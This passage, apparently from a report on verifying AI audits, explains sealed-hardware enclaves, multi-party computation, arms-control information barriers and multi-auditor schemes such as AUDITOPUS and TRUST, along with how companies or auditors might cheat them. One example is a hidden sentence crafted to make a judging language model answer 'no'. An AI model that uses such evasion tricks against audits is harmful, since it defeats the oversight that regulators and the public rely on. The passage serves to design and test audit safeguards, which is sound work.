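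4. The lender encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts its applications, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test. The chip encrypts whatever the enclave holds in memory, so the machine's owner sees only scrambled data.
6. The enclave signs the result together with the fingerprints of the program, the model and the applications.
7. It releases the verdict and the signature, erases the rest and shuts down.

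The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips' keys, so anyone can check that an attestation came from a genuine chip. Each side also supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include, which prevents the machine's owner from replaying an old attestation.

An auditor who made up totals of 560 and 520 would have no such signature. But an auditor could still run the audit several times and publish only the best result, so every run should appear in a public log as soon as it starts. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) points out that the log's operator could also cheat by showing different readers conflicting histories or bringing back an old one. Readers can detect conflicting histories by comparing their copies, and they can detect the return of an old history by keeping earlier copies.

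### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype on Amazon's cloud servers. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available Meta model with eight billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, one each for multiple-choice questions, summarization and toxic replies.

The enclave had little memory and no graphics chip, so the team compressed the model. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. The rates of toxic replies were similar, at 2.4% and 2.6%. An enclave can compress the model itself and sign a statement that links the two versions. This proves where the compressed model came from, but the two may still behave differently.

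Producing 100,000 tokens took about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with about eight minutes and 12 cents on the graphics chip, so the enclave was 48 times as expensive. Schnabl and colleagues give the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares an ordinary processor with the graphics chip and leaves out the cost of the enclave, which roughly doubles the price again. They expect enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times.

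The design also lets a customer send a question to the audited model in another enclave after the test and get back an answer with a signature linking it to the model that passed. Like a zero-knowledge proof for each decision, this would expose a lender that had switched models. A refused applicant could also use the signature in court.

The auditor has more freedom here than in the seven steps above, because it agrees on the test program with a regulator and the provider never sees the program. If the program output "pass" for every model, the enclave would still sign the result, and the public would see only the program's fingerprint. Relying parties therefore depend on the regulator to read the code. The auditor could publish the program and the questions once they are too old to reuse, and the fingerprint would show that they were the ones used in the audit.

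### A secret test of a secret model

In the pilot that Trask and colleagues describe, two organisations used an enclave to test a commercial model on a private benchmark while keeping each organisation's material hidden from the other. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a nonprofit evaluation institute, supplied prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The prompts came from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark, which no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts.

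Both sides may also want to hide parts of their code. Trask and colleagues propose that the enclave's software check that hidden code calls only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. AVERI went ahead with the pilot knowing it could not inspect everything, because Gemini's software used proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace.

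Google also owned the cloud servers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. In principle, an enclave protects its users unless the machine's owner colludes with the chip maker, but here the owner also had a motive to read the prompts. The pilot protected AVERI more than a promise not to read them would have, but less than the full design would.

It gave relying parties very little protection from AVERI, whose staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. Someone who doubted AVERI's grading would have no signature to check. A grading program inside the enclave could have provided one, but the two sides would have had to agree on how it graded the answers.

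Sealed graphics chips have made the computing practical. Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and almost nothing for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that two models produced 17.7% and 21.1% fewer tokens per second. Even that is far less than the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve, one of the newest proof systems, still needs 70 to 95 times as much computing as the model alone, and Schnabl and colleagues describe an earlier one as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now cause most of the delay.

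Sealed hardware has also limited the size of the models an auditor can test. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described sealed graphics chips as limited to work that fits on one chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) described a newer system that also encrypts the links between several chips. This lets an auditor test larger models, but sealing a training run on thousands of chips is much harder.

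### The auditor in a box

A short program can count loan approvals, but many questions about an AI company require judgment. Checking whether a company trained a model on its customers' private messages, for example, could mean reading millions of records. In a design called the "auditor in a box", an open language model inside sealed hardware reads the records and answers only questions that the auditor and the company have both agreed on.

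The two sides first sign a plan that fixes the records, the exact wording of the questions and the form of the answers. A simple program can then block any answer except "yes" or "no", so that each run reveals at most one bit of information, even if the language model malfunctions.

This might have helped with METR's assessment of Anthropic, where the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A box could have computed answers to a few agreed questions about that evidence without revealing it. But the box cannot detect whether the company left records out. An embedded assessor could set up the questions, have the box compute the answers every week, and return occasionally to check that it still receives the real records.

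Both sides also have to trust the judging model. If it is open, each side can test it beforehand, but a dishonest company can also experiment on its own copy until it finds a sentence that makes the model answer "no", then hide that sentence in its records. The auditor could prevent this by supplying a secret model, but a rigged model could leak the company's secrets through its answers, for example by reporting a violation whenever the company was using a technique that the auditor's other clients wanted to know about. If five models from different suppliers voted instead, someone would have to rig three of them to control the answer. The vote would help less if the same hidden sentence fooled all five.

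The model will also make mistakes. A wrongly accused company should be able to submit more records for another audit in the box. A guilty company could abuse this by appealing repeatedly with slightly different records. If each appeal had an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing the company, the chance that at least one of ten appeals would succeed is about 65%. A public log of appeals would expose repeated attempts without revealing the records.

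If the auditor is working for the company, the two can agree on a test that the company is sure to pass, and the sealed hardware will report the result accurately. Publishing the audit plan lets people who rely on the audit judge whether it was the right test.

### The chip maker, the machine's owner and the code

A chip maker that misused its certification keys could make an ordinary computer look like a sealed one. The lender and the auditor would then send their secrets to a machine whose owner could read them and sign any result. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the lowest layers of a chip's software, because the makers keep the source code secret.

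Since 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines have broken such protections, and the makers have generally replied that their products aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. The provider is therefore the wrong party to house the machine, because it has a motive to tamper and plenty of time to do so. A cloud company with no stake in the audit would be better, although its staff could still take bribes.

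The agreed code can also leak one party's data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* notes that sealing a program does not by itself stop the program from sending data over the network or writing it to disk. The lender can use the attestation to confirm which program is running, but somebody the lender trusts has to read that program.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. This can make a false result less likely, but it also makes secrets more likely to leak. Suppose each of three makers' chips has an independent 10% chance of being broken. If a result needs all three signatures, the chance of a false one is one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one chip leaks the model is 27%.

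### A total from secret shares

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, and it needs no special chip.

Suppose three auditors have each tested part of the lender's business and found 120, 95 and 140 approvals in group B. They want to know the total without revealing their own counts. Each auditor splits its count into three random-looking shares that equal the count if only the last three digits of their sum are kept. The first auditor splits 120 into 417, 865 and 838, which add up to 2,120. It keeps the first share and sends one of the remaining two to each of the other auditors.

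| | Held by auditor 1 | Held by auditor 2 | Held by auditor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 120 | 417 | 865 | 838 |
| Shares of 95 | 302 | 541 | 252 |
| Shares of 140 | 726 | 90 | 324 |
| Sum, last three digits | 445 | 496 | 414 |

Each auditor adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 1,355, so the total is 355.

Any two shares of a count reveal nothing about it, because the count could still be any number from 0 to 999, depending on the third share. But if the first two auditors collude, they can subtract their own counts from the total of 355 and learn that the third auditor's count was 140. No method can prevent this if every auditor learns the total.

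This simple version works if the auditors are honest-but-curious. If the third auditor is malicious and announces 464 instead of 414, the total becomes 405 and nobody notices. Stronger versions pair each secret number with a second number, the first multiplied by a key that no single party knows. Anyone who changes the first number would have to guess the key to change the second to match, so the parties almost always detect the change and stop. This protects the calculation, but an auditor can still enter a false count at the start.

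Adding shared numbers is fast because each party works on its own shares. The parties have to exchange messages to multiply two shared numbers, and a single answer from an AI model can require billions of multiplications.

### Arc

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a framework that uses joint computation to audit models trained or run on secret data. For example, several banks might want to train a credit model together without showing one another their customers' files. Each bank would be a data owner, one or more companies would own the finished model, and loan applicants would be clients. Separate groups of computing parties would handle the training, the loan decisions and the audits.

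Arc allows for malicious parties, but each joint calculation needs at least one honest computing party, and at least one of the people who supply data or receive results must also be honest. Faster versions require a majority of the computing parties to be honest. The experiments used one of these faster versions with three computing parties, so at least two had to be honest.

Most of the audits in earlier sections happen before anyone complains. Arc is mainly for audits afterwards, when a refused applicant wants to know why. The main danger then is that the company will present a different, fairer model. Arc prevents this with receipts:

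1. When training ends, the model owner gets a receipt with commitments to the training data and the model, signed by the data owners and the computing parties.
2. When an applicant gets a decision, the receipt grows to include commitments to the application and the answer, and the model owner signs it. The applicant keeps it.
3. If the applicant later asks for an audit, everyone enters their original data and model into a new joint calculation. The computing parties check each input against the receipt.
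4. If an input does not match, the calculation stops and the computing parties learn who was responsible. Otherwise, the applicant receives the audit's answer.

Recomputing ordinary commitments in a joint calculation would be very slow. Arc instead uses the same kind of check as a zero-knowledge proof, treating the model's numbers as a polynomial and finding its value at a random point. If a tiny model consists of the numbers 3, 5 and 2 and the random point is 10, the value is

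3 × 10 + 5 × 10² + 2 × 10³ = 2,530

If the owner enters 3, 5 and 4, the value is 4,530, which does not match the commitment. Adding a random number hides the model, as in those proofs. The check is fast because each party can do nearly all of it on its own shares.

An audit can test whether small changes to an application would alter the decision, or whether the model treats similar people alike. It can also estimate which facts about an applicant, or which training examples, most influenced the decision.

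The receipts add little time to joint training. With honest-but-curious computing parties on a fast local network, training an image classifier with 3.9 million parameters took 15 hours, and Arc added about four minutes. One older kind of commitment would have added about ten hours, and another about eight days. Arc's receipts took up 720 bytes per decision, but producing one took from a few seconds to a few minutes, at least ten times as long as the decision.

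The joint calculation is still the slowest part. The largest model Lycklama and colleagues tested had 85 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the one in Attestable Audits. Adapting it to a reading task with 2,500 examples would have taken an estimated 5.4 days. They did not test audits of this model with malicious parties on a slow network, because that would have been difficult even with the best methods available. Arc is practical today for a lender with a small model, but not for the owner of a large chatbot.

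In later work, Trask and colleagues use sealed hardware to get the same kind of result faster. In their example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer. They check an enclave's attestation, send the enclave their bank balances and receive only the answer. This method requires an honest chip maker instead of an honest computing party. Auditors of small models could combine the two methods by running each computing party on a different maker's chips, so that one broken chip would expose only one set of shares.

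### Devices that both rivals can trust

Two hostile governments may not find any chip maker, cloud company or third party that they both trust. Nuclear inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. To confirm that an object is a warhead before a country dismantles it, an inspector can measure its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal how the warhead works. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes devices called information barriers, which take the measurement and show only "pass" or "fail". The host country has to believe the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to believe the host has not rigged it.

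The host and the inspector each want to be the last to examine the device, but only one of them can be. If the inspector takes it apart after the measurement, it may still contain secrets. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) proposes a solution. The two countries design the device together, and the host checks several identical copies. The inspector then randomly picks one copy to use and one or more to take home and dismantle. Both sides seal the remaining copies as spares. Before the measurement, they test the chosen copy together.

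Suppose the host presents ten copies, and the inspector uses one and takes three home. If the host has rigged two, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged copy and takes home only good ones is

2/10 × 2/3 ≈ 13%

The inspector has a 53% chance of taking home at least one rigged copy. The host could not improve its odds of success by rigging more or fewer copies. An AI company and its auditor could choose servers for a sealed audit in the same way.

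These odds hold only if the inspector can recognize a rigged copy and nobody alters the chosen one later. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that the second condition is especially hard to meet when a large device stays in the host's building, far from the border. They also doubt that red and green lights alone will convince an inspector who is used to seeing the data.

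Even yes-or-no answers can leak a secret if the auditor asks enough questions. If an auditor could ask whether the lender's gap was above 0.5, then above 0.25 and so on, ten answers would locate it to within about 0.001. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance which questions the auditor can ask and how many.

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) reports that the barrier indicates whether the ratio of two types of plutonium is above an agreed threshold, and that it worked in laboratory tests. A 2010 exercise showed that an inspection also depends heavily on the barrier's surroundings. British hosts, playing a country with nuclear weapons, withheld the building plans and would not explain how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors could not rule out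 that the hosts could fool the detector, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no such device had won wide acceptance despite about thirty years of research, because neither side could be sure that modern electronics contained no hidden switches. Their own prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors. The processor's designers are very unlikely to have planned for cheating at warhead inspections decades later, and experts have mapped every transistor. The prototype could tell a reference source of radiation from a slightly different one in two to three minutes, though nobody tried it on a real warhead. An Apple IIe could count 2,000 loan decisions but not run a modern language model.

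### Proposals for AI agreements between states

Some researchers want to build the trusted device into AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms that would act as a trusted third party and let states check one another's compliance without seeing technical secrets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one kind of agreement in which the chips would only provide evidence. If a state could not show that it had complied, the other states would have to respond themselves, probably by ceasing to comply too.

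Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, doubt that rivals could come to trust the same chip, because someone could tamper with it during design, manufacture or packaging, and nobody could repair it afterwards. In their design, a device at the data center's connection to the outside world computes fingerprints of everything that goes in or out and sends them to the inspector, while the host keeps the data. The inspector later picks fingerprints at random, and the host has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which checks whether the host's declared work could have produced that data. If the host has misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 such checks have a 96% chance of exposing it.

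The device contains no processor that both sides have to trust. A simple optical splitter gives the host a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the host can check that only fingerprints get out. The two sides generate the random numbers jointly, much as the lender and the auditor drew their sample. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Inspectors would still have to watch the building for hidden cables and transmitters. The device would not prevent a secret computation, although it would make the results hard to get out.

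*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests several separate layers of checks, so that no single device has to be perfect. One layer uses small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that visits to data centers can often replace technical methods that do not work yet. Such visits require the host to be much more open, which the devices were meant to avoid.

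The nuclear comparison also has a limit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while AI has no comparable test for harm that has not happened yet. Rival states could build a device that confirms which model is running or how much computing it used, but they would have to agree on what to measure before a device could check whether the model was safe.

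## Several auditors, some of whom may be working for the company

Most audits have a single auditor, and if that auditor lies, nobody else has the data to notice. Using several auditors removes this single point of failure. It can also make the audit more accurate, because the records that make good test questions, such as loan applications, patient records and job histories, are spread across many organisations. Privacy law may stop those organisations from sharing them.

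With twenty auditors, though, the company has twenty chances to find one who will lie. The lie may be hard to spot because honest auditors' figures also differ. A housing charity and a private bank see very different applicants, so a report that disagrees with all the others could be false or could be the only one that covers an unusual group of applicants.

### What honest auditors gain by sharing

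*Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studies auditors who are all honest. Each checks the same model for a different kind of unfairness. For example, one compares men with women while another compares older people with younger ones. Every applicant has both a gender and an age, so each auditor can also use the other's questions. When two auditors shared their questions and the answers, their average error fell by 17.4% to 24.6% on three datasets. Doubling the number of random questions would reduce the error by about 29%, so sharing provided most of the benefit of doubling.

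Planning the questions together can make the result worse. If five auditors each check one yes-or-no characteristic, the characteristics divide people into 2⁵ = 32 subgroups. Asking the same number of questions about each subgroup seems fair, but in all three datasets the largest subgroup contained at least a tenth of the people and would get only one thirty-second of the questions. The estimate for that subgroup is poor, and the subgroup counts heavily in the total. With census data, the error began to rise again when a fifth auditor joined the plan. When auditors chose their own questions and shared the answers afterwards, their results kept improving. This approach also suits auditors who distrust one another, because nobody has to reveal questions in advance.

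### Why auditors should add up their counts

Auditors with confidential files cannot share their questions even afterwards, but they can share counts. Suppose four honest auditors test the lender. The first three have files only from applicants with strong credit records, whom the model treats alike. Auditor 4 has the files from all the other applicants.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
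|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 |
| Auditor 2 | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0 |
| Auditor 3 | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 | 0 |
| Auditor 4 | 240 of 600 | 120 of 600 | 0.20 |
| Total | 600 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.12 |

The average of the four gaps is 0.05, so the lender passes. Adding up the counts gives the true gap of 0.12, and the lender fails. The average is wrong because it gives Auditor 1's 200 applications as much weight as Auditor 4's 1,200.

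Real files can differ much more than this. Biswas and colleagues divided online comments very unevenly among 20 honest auditors checking a model with a true gap of 0.23. The middle 90% of the auditors' own estimates covered a range of 1.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and many auditors misidentified which group the model disadvantaged.

Adding up counts is accurate when every auditor is honest, but a dishonest auditor can gain as much influence as it wants by reporting larger counts. Suppose a fifth auditor, who works for the lender, reports 9,000 applications from each group with half of each approved. The totals become 5,100 of 10,000 and 4,980 of 10,000, and the gap shrinks to 0.012. If no auditor may report more than 1,200 applications, the fifth auditor can report only 600 from each group. With half of each approved, the gap is 0.075 and the lender still fails. A dishonest auditor could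 shrink the gap further within the limit by choosing its figures more carefully, so a limit alone is not enough.

Statisticians often deal with suspect figures by ignoring the extreme ones. They can use the median, which is the middle figure when all are in order, or a trimmed mean, which drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest figures and averages the rest. Both work well when honest figures are close together, because extreme lies are ignored and small ones barely change the result. But the median of the four honest auditors' gaps is 0, and so is the mean after dropping the highest and lowest. The lender would pass under either method, because both ignore the only auditor who saw the applicants it treats unfairly.

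### How AUDITOPUS works

AUDITOPUS, the scheme that Biswas and colleagues propose, compares each auditor with its own past instead of with the other auditors. The audit takes place in rounds:

1. Every auditor draws a fixed number of applications at random from its own files, submits them and records the decisions. It never uses the same application twice.
2. It adds the results to four running totals, which are the applications and approvals in each group, and signs the totals together with the round number.
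3. It sends a few other auditors the latest signed totals from everyone it has heard from, and they pass these on. A newer total replaces an older one from the same auditor, so nothing counts twice.
4. Each auditor works out how much every other auditor's totals have grown and gives the growth a suspicion score, S.
5. It multiplies the new counts by the weight (1 + S)⁻², adds up everyone's weighted counts and computes the gap.

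After the last round, each auditor compares its estimate of the gap with the tolerance and reaches a verdict.

The suspicion score depends on three figures: the share of new applications that come from group A, and the approval rate in each group. The auditor's earlier totals show what to expect for each figure. If they suggest a rate p, and the new counts contain s approvals among m applications, the deviation is

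z = (s − m × p) / √(m × p × (1 − p))

S is the largest of the three deviations, ignoring signs, and cannot exceed 8.

For example, suppose an auditor has so far reported that the lender approved 60% of its group A applicants, and its next round includes 150 more of them. The other auditors expect about 90 approvals, with a standard deviation of 6. If the auditor reports 96 and its other two figures are closer to what the others expect, S is 1 and the new counts get a weight of 1/4. If it reports 135, S is 7.5 and the weight is about 1/72. An honest auditor therefore loses some influence when it has bad luck, but far less than an auditor whose results change suddenly.

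An honest auditor keeps drawing from the same files, so its rates stay roughly constant. A dishonest auditor who wants to cancel out the others' findings has to keep adjusting its figures as those findings come in, which raises its score. It cannot make up for this later, because the weights are final. An auditor's first report gets full weight, since there are no earlier reports to compare it with.

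The rule against reusing applications matters even when every auditor is honest. Auditors with few applications run out early while those with many continue, so by the end each application has counted once. When Biswas and colleagues allowed repeats, auditors with few applications had as much influence as auditors with many, and the estimated gap for one model stayed near 0.16, although the true gap was 0.23.

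### Tests with up to 19 dishonest auditors

Biswas and colleagues simulated audits of two language models with 20 honest auditors and 1 to 19 dishonest ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B guessed people's occupations from short biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B judged whether online comments in the Civil Comments dataset were toxic. Each auditor submitted 300 questions per round for up to 150 rounds. The tolerance was 0.05, and all six cases were unfair by that standard. In the worst case, the model labelled 30% of the women in healthcare as nurses but only 3% of the men. The table shows how often the unfair model passed in each case.

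| Case and true gap | No defense | Median | Trimmed mean | AUDITOPUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios, 0.27 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Bias in Bios, 0.15 | 97% | 46% | 71% | 0% |
| Bias in Bios, 0.06 | 100% | 20% | 53% | 9% |
| All Bias in Bios cases | 97% | 24% | 41% | 3% |
| Civil Comments, 0.23 | 95% | 42% | 63% | 0% |
| Civil Comments, 0.19 | 99% | 33% | 35% | 0% |
| Civil Comments, 0.06 | 97% | 68% | 80% | 78% |
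| All Civil Comments cases | 97% | 48% | 59% | 26% |

On Bias in Bios, AUDITOPUS reduced the average error in the estimated gap from 0.158 to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for the median and 0.090 for the trimmed mean. On Civil Comments, the median and the trimmed mean were less accurate than no defense at all.

The remaining error usually favors the company. With 19 dishonest auditors, the largest gap appeared to be about 0.18 when it was actually 0.27. The model still failed, but a regulator that based its fine on the size of the gap would have set the fine too low.

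AUDITOPUS did badly on the Civil Comments model whose gap was 0.06, passing it in half of the audits even when every auditor was honest and in all of them when 19 were dishonest. That gap is only 0.01 above the tolerance, and honest auditors lose enough weight by chance to shift the estimate by about that much. Biswas and colleagues think auditors with such different files can barely resolve a gap this close to the tolerance. The body commissioning the audit could treat results near the tolerance as undecided and order another audit with a more representative sample.

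AUDITOPUS also needs enough rounds to build up a history. When auditors submitted 3,000 questions at a time, some audits lasted only about six rounds, and the Bias in Bios model with a gap of 0.06 passed in 40% of them.

The simulated liars all adjusted their figures every round, which is the behavior AUDITOPUS is designed to catch. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that liars who keep their figures steady can evade this kind of check, but argue that such liars could not then respond to what the honest auditors report. That may not be much of a handicap for a liar who works for the company, because the company probably knows its own gap before the audit starts. The most useful next test would use liars who keep their figures steady.

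### What AUDITOPUS takes for granted

AUDITOPUS has no central party that collects the counts, but somebody must approve the auditors before they join. Otherwise, the lender could register 50 shell organisations as auditors and outvote everyone else. Whoever approves the auditors is acting as a coordinator and may be biased too.

The assumption that dishonest auditors do not coordinate is implausible, because a company that has recruited three auditors can easily give them all the same instructions. Biswas and colleagues did not test what a coordinated group could do.

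The honest auditors' combined files must also represent the people the model serves, and the provider must answer the auditors as it would answer anyone else. If it recognizes their questions and treats group B better in its answers to them, every honest auditor will report false figures that stay consistent from round to round. The oblivious audit that Godinot and colleagues designed guards against this, but only if the auditor is honest. An audit may well need both methods, but nobody has yet tested them together.

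In the experiments, one party, such as a regulator, collected every auditor's final estimate and took the median. The dishonest auditors all reported a gap of zero. If most auditors are honest, the median cannot be more favorable to the company than the most favorable honest estimate. But the party that takes the median could announce a different number. To prevent this, the auditors could publish their signed totals so that anyone can repeat the calculation. If the totals are sensitive, the auditors could compute the result through secure multi-party computation. That party would then no longer control the calculation, though it would still control which auditors take part and what the tolerance is.

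### Committees that vote

Adding up counts does not work for questions that require judgment, such as whether an argument is sound. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voting system for the written reasoning that many language models produce before they answer. The system divides the reasoning into steps, and several auditors vote on each. Programs check the arithmetic, language models check arguments of moderate difficulty and people check the hardest ones. Each auditor sees only a few steps, which makes it harder to copy the company's methods. Auditors commit to their votes before anyone reveals a vote, so that they cannot copy each other. A step passes if enough of its auditors approve it, and the whole argument passes if enough steps do.

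Huang and colleagues say the system gives correct results even if 30% of participants are malicious. Their proof assumes that auditors make mistakes independently, that programs make none, and that only the human auditors may be malicious. With error rates of 5% for language models and 30% for people, they calculate an accuracy above 99.99% for a suitable passing threshold. In an experiment on 200 problems with known answers, the system's accuracy was much lower, at 72.4%, compared with 68.7% for a simple majority vote among language models. When the team reversed 20% of the votes, these figures fell to 63.4% and 61.4%, narrowing the system's advantage from 3.7 to 2 percentage points.

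Payment creates another problem. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor earns 6 units for a correct vote and can lose 8 for a wrong one. An honest person who is wrong 30% of the time, and pays the penalty for half of those mistakes, earns on average

0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3

per step. But Huang and colleagues estimate that 70% to 85% of steps are correct anyway. If 80% are, an auditor who approves everything without reading it earns

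0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 8 = 4

Auditors would earn more by being lazy than by working honestly. Huang and colleagues suggest planting steps with known errors to catch lazy auditors. With these payments, reading the steps would pay as well as skipping them only once 30% of all steps were wrong, which would require about one planted error for every seven real steps. A heavier penalty for missing a planted error would reduce the number needed.

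*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the system that gives more weight to the votes of auditors who have deposited more money. This makes it expensive to create fake auditors, but a large AI company could afford to fund many deposits through intermediaries.

Committees are more reliable when the members can check a fact by repeating a calculation. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a customer who pays a contractor to train a model and wants to know whether the contractor followed the agreed method. The contractor commits to copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. Some intervals are then chosen at random, and each committee member repeats the training for those intervals and votes on whether the results match the saved copies. Because chips round numbers differently, the members allow for differences of the size seen in honest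 runs.

None of the kinds of cheating Su and colleagues tried got past the check. Fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals failed it when the training set-up stayed the same, and checking one language model added 14.3% in computing overhead. But OVIG assumes that most committee members are honest and leaves the choice of members to other systems. Members also see the training data and parts of the model, which would be unacceptable to a company that wants to keep these secret.

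### When one honest auditor is enough

A referee who can find out who is right with little computation doesn't need a vote. *Verde* (2025) describes a method for customers who hire several companies to run the same machine-learning program. If two companies report different results, the referee finds the first step where their calculations diverged and reruns only that step. By repeatedly halving the range to search, the referee can find it in about 20 comparisons, even in a program with a million steps. The method needs only one honest company, whereas a majority vote gives the right answer only if most of them are honest.

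*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses a similar idea to determine which of two black-box models is more accurate. In its example, the models predict how proteins interact, and checking a single prediction can take an expensive laboratory experiment. Two competing parties, at least one of them honest, report the models' predictions and the true answers. If they disagree about anything, the referee checks one disputed value and from then on relies on the party that was right. The referee needs only one experiment, but in the most precise version the parties may have to do an enormous amount of computing.

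Two auditors of the lender could submit the same list of 2,000 applications. If one reports 480 approvals in group B and the other reports 550, their records must differ on at least 70 applications. The referee picks one of these applications and looks up the decision, which the lender should have committed to beforehand.

The method works for any number of auditors, as long as they all use the same questions and each can call in the referee. It fails if every auditor tells the same lie, because no auditor will dispute it. It also cannot settle a disagreement about whether a company's safety measures are adequate, because no single fact decides the answer.

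### The odds of a dishonest majority

When a vote is unavoidable, the size of the committee matters. Suppose 30% of a large pool of auditors is dishonest and a fair lottery chooses nine of them. The chances of drawing exactly five, exactly six, and seven or more dishonest members add up to

0.074 + 0.021 + 0.004 ≈ 0.10

About one committee in ten would therefore have a dishonest majority. With 25 members, the chance falls to 1.7%, and with 51 to 0.14%. But if 60% of the pool is dishonest, enlarging the committee raises the chance of a dishonest majority, from 73% with nine members to 85% with 25.

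The committee could also require more than a simple majority. If at least seven of nine members must approve the lender, dishonest members who want a false pass have enough votes only 0.4% of the time. But if the dishonest members work for a competitor and want the lender to fail, three of them can block approval, and 54% of the time the committee will include at least three. A stricter rule makes sense only when a false pass would do much more harm than a false failure.

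Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so a committee of 51 is not feasible. But a small pool also limits the number of dishonest auditors. If six out of 20 auditors are dishonest, a random committee of nine has a dishonest majority only 3.8% of the time, and a committee of 13 never does, because a majority would take seven. With so few auditors, the coordinator might do best to invite them all, if the company will admit them and someone will pay for it.

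### Shared funders and shared methods

These odds assume that each auditor's honesty is independent of the others'. Suppose instead that all the auditors depend on one donor, who has a 30% chance of pressuring them to pass the lender. Each auditor still has a 30% chance of being dishonest, but they are all dishonest together, so the chance of a dishonest majority is 30% whether the committee has nine members or 51. If three donors each support three of the nine members and decide independently, the chance falls to 22%. It returns to 10% only if the nine members have nine independent donors.

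Honest auditors can also make the same mistakes if they use the same methods. Researchers have measured this in panels of language models, which companies increasingly use to judge other models' answers. A common formula treats a panel of k judges as equivalent to

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent ones, where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If φ is 0, all k judges count in full. If it is 1, the panel is worth one judge.

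*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The panel was no better than its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product descriptions, 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 between judges built on models from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so choosing different developers helped only partly.

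Choosing more capable judges does not make them independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which three different companies make. Each was right more than 90% of the time on a standard test, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its value from 1.9 independent judges to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, so a coordinator should not choose bad judges just because they are different.

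Human evaluators of AI systems may be more independent than language models, but many use the same benchmarks, once worked at the same companies and receive money from the same group of donors. A coordinator can limit the number of committee members who share a funder and ask some members to use different methods. It can also test for shared mistakes, as Hossain and colleagues recommend for language models, by giving every auditor a few cases whose answers it already knows. If the auditors know which cases are tests, this will not expose those who work for the lender, because they have no reason to lie until they are judging the lender's own model.
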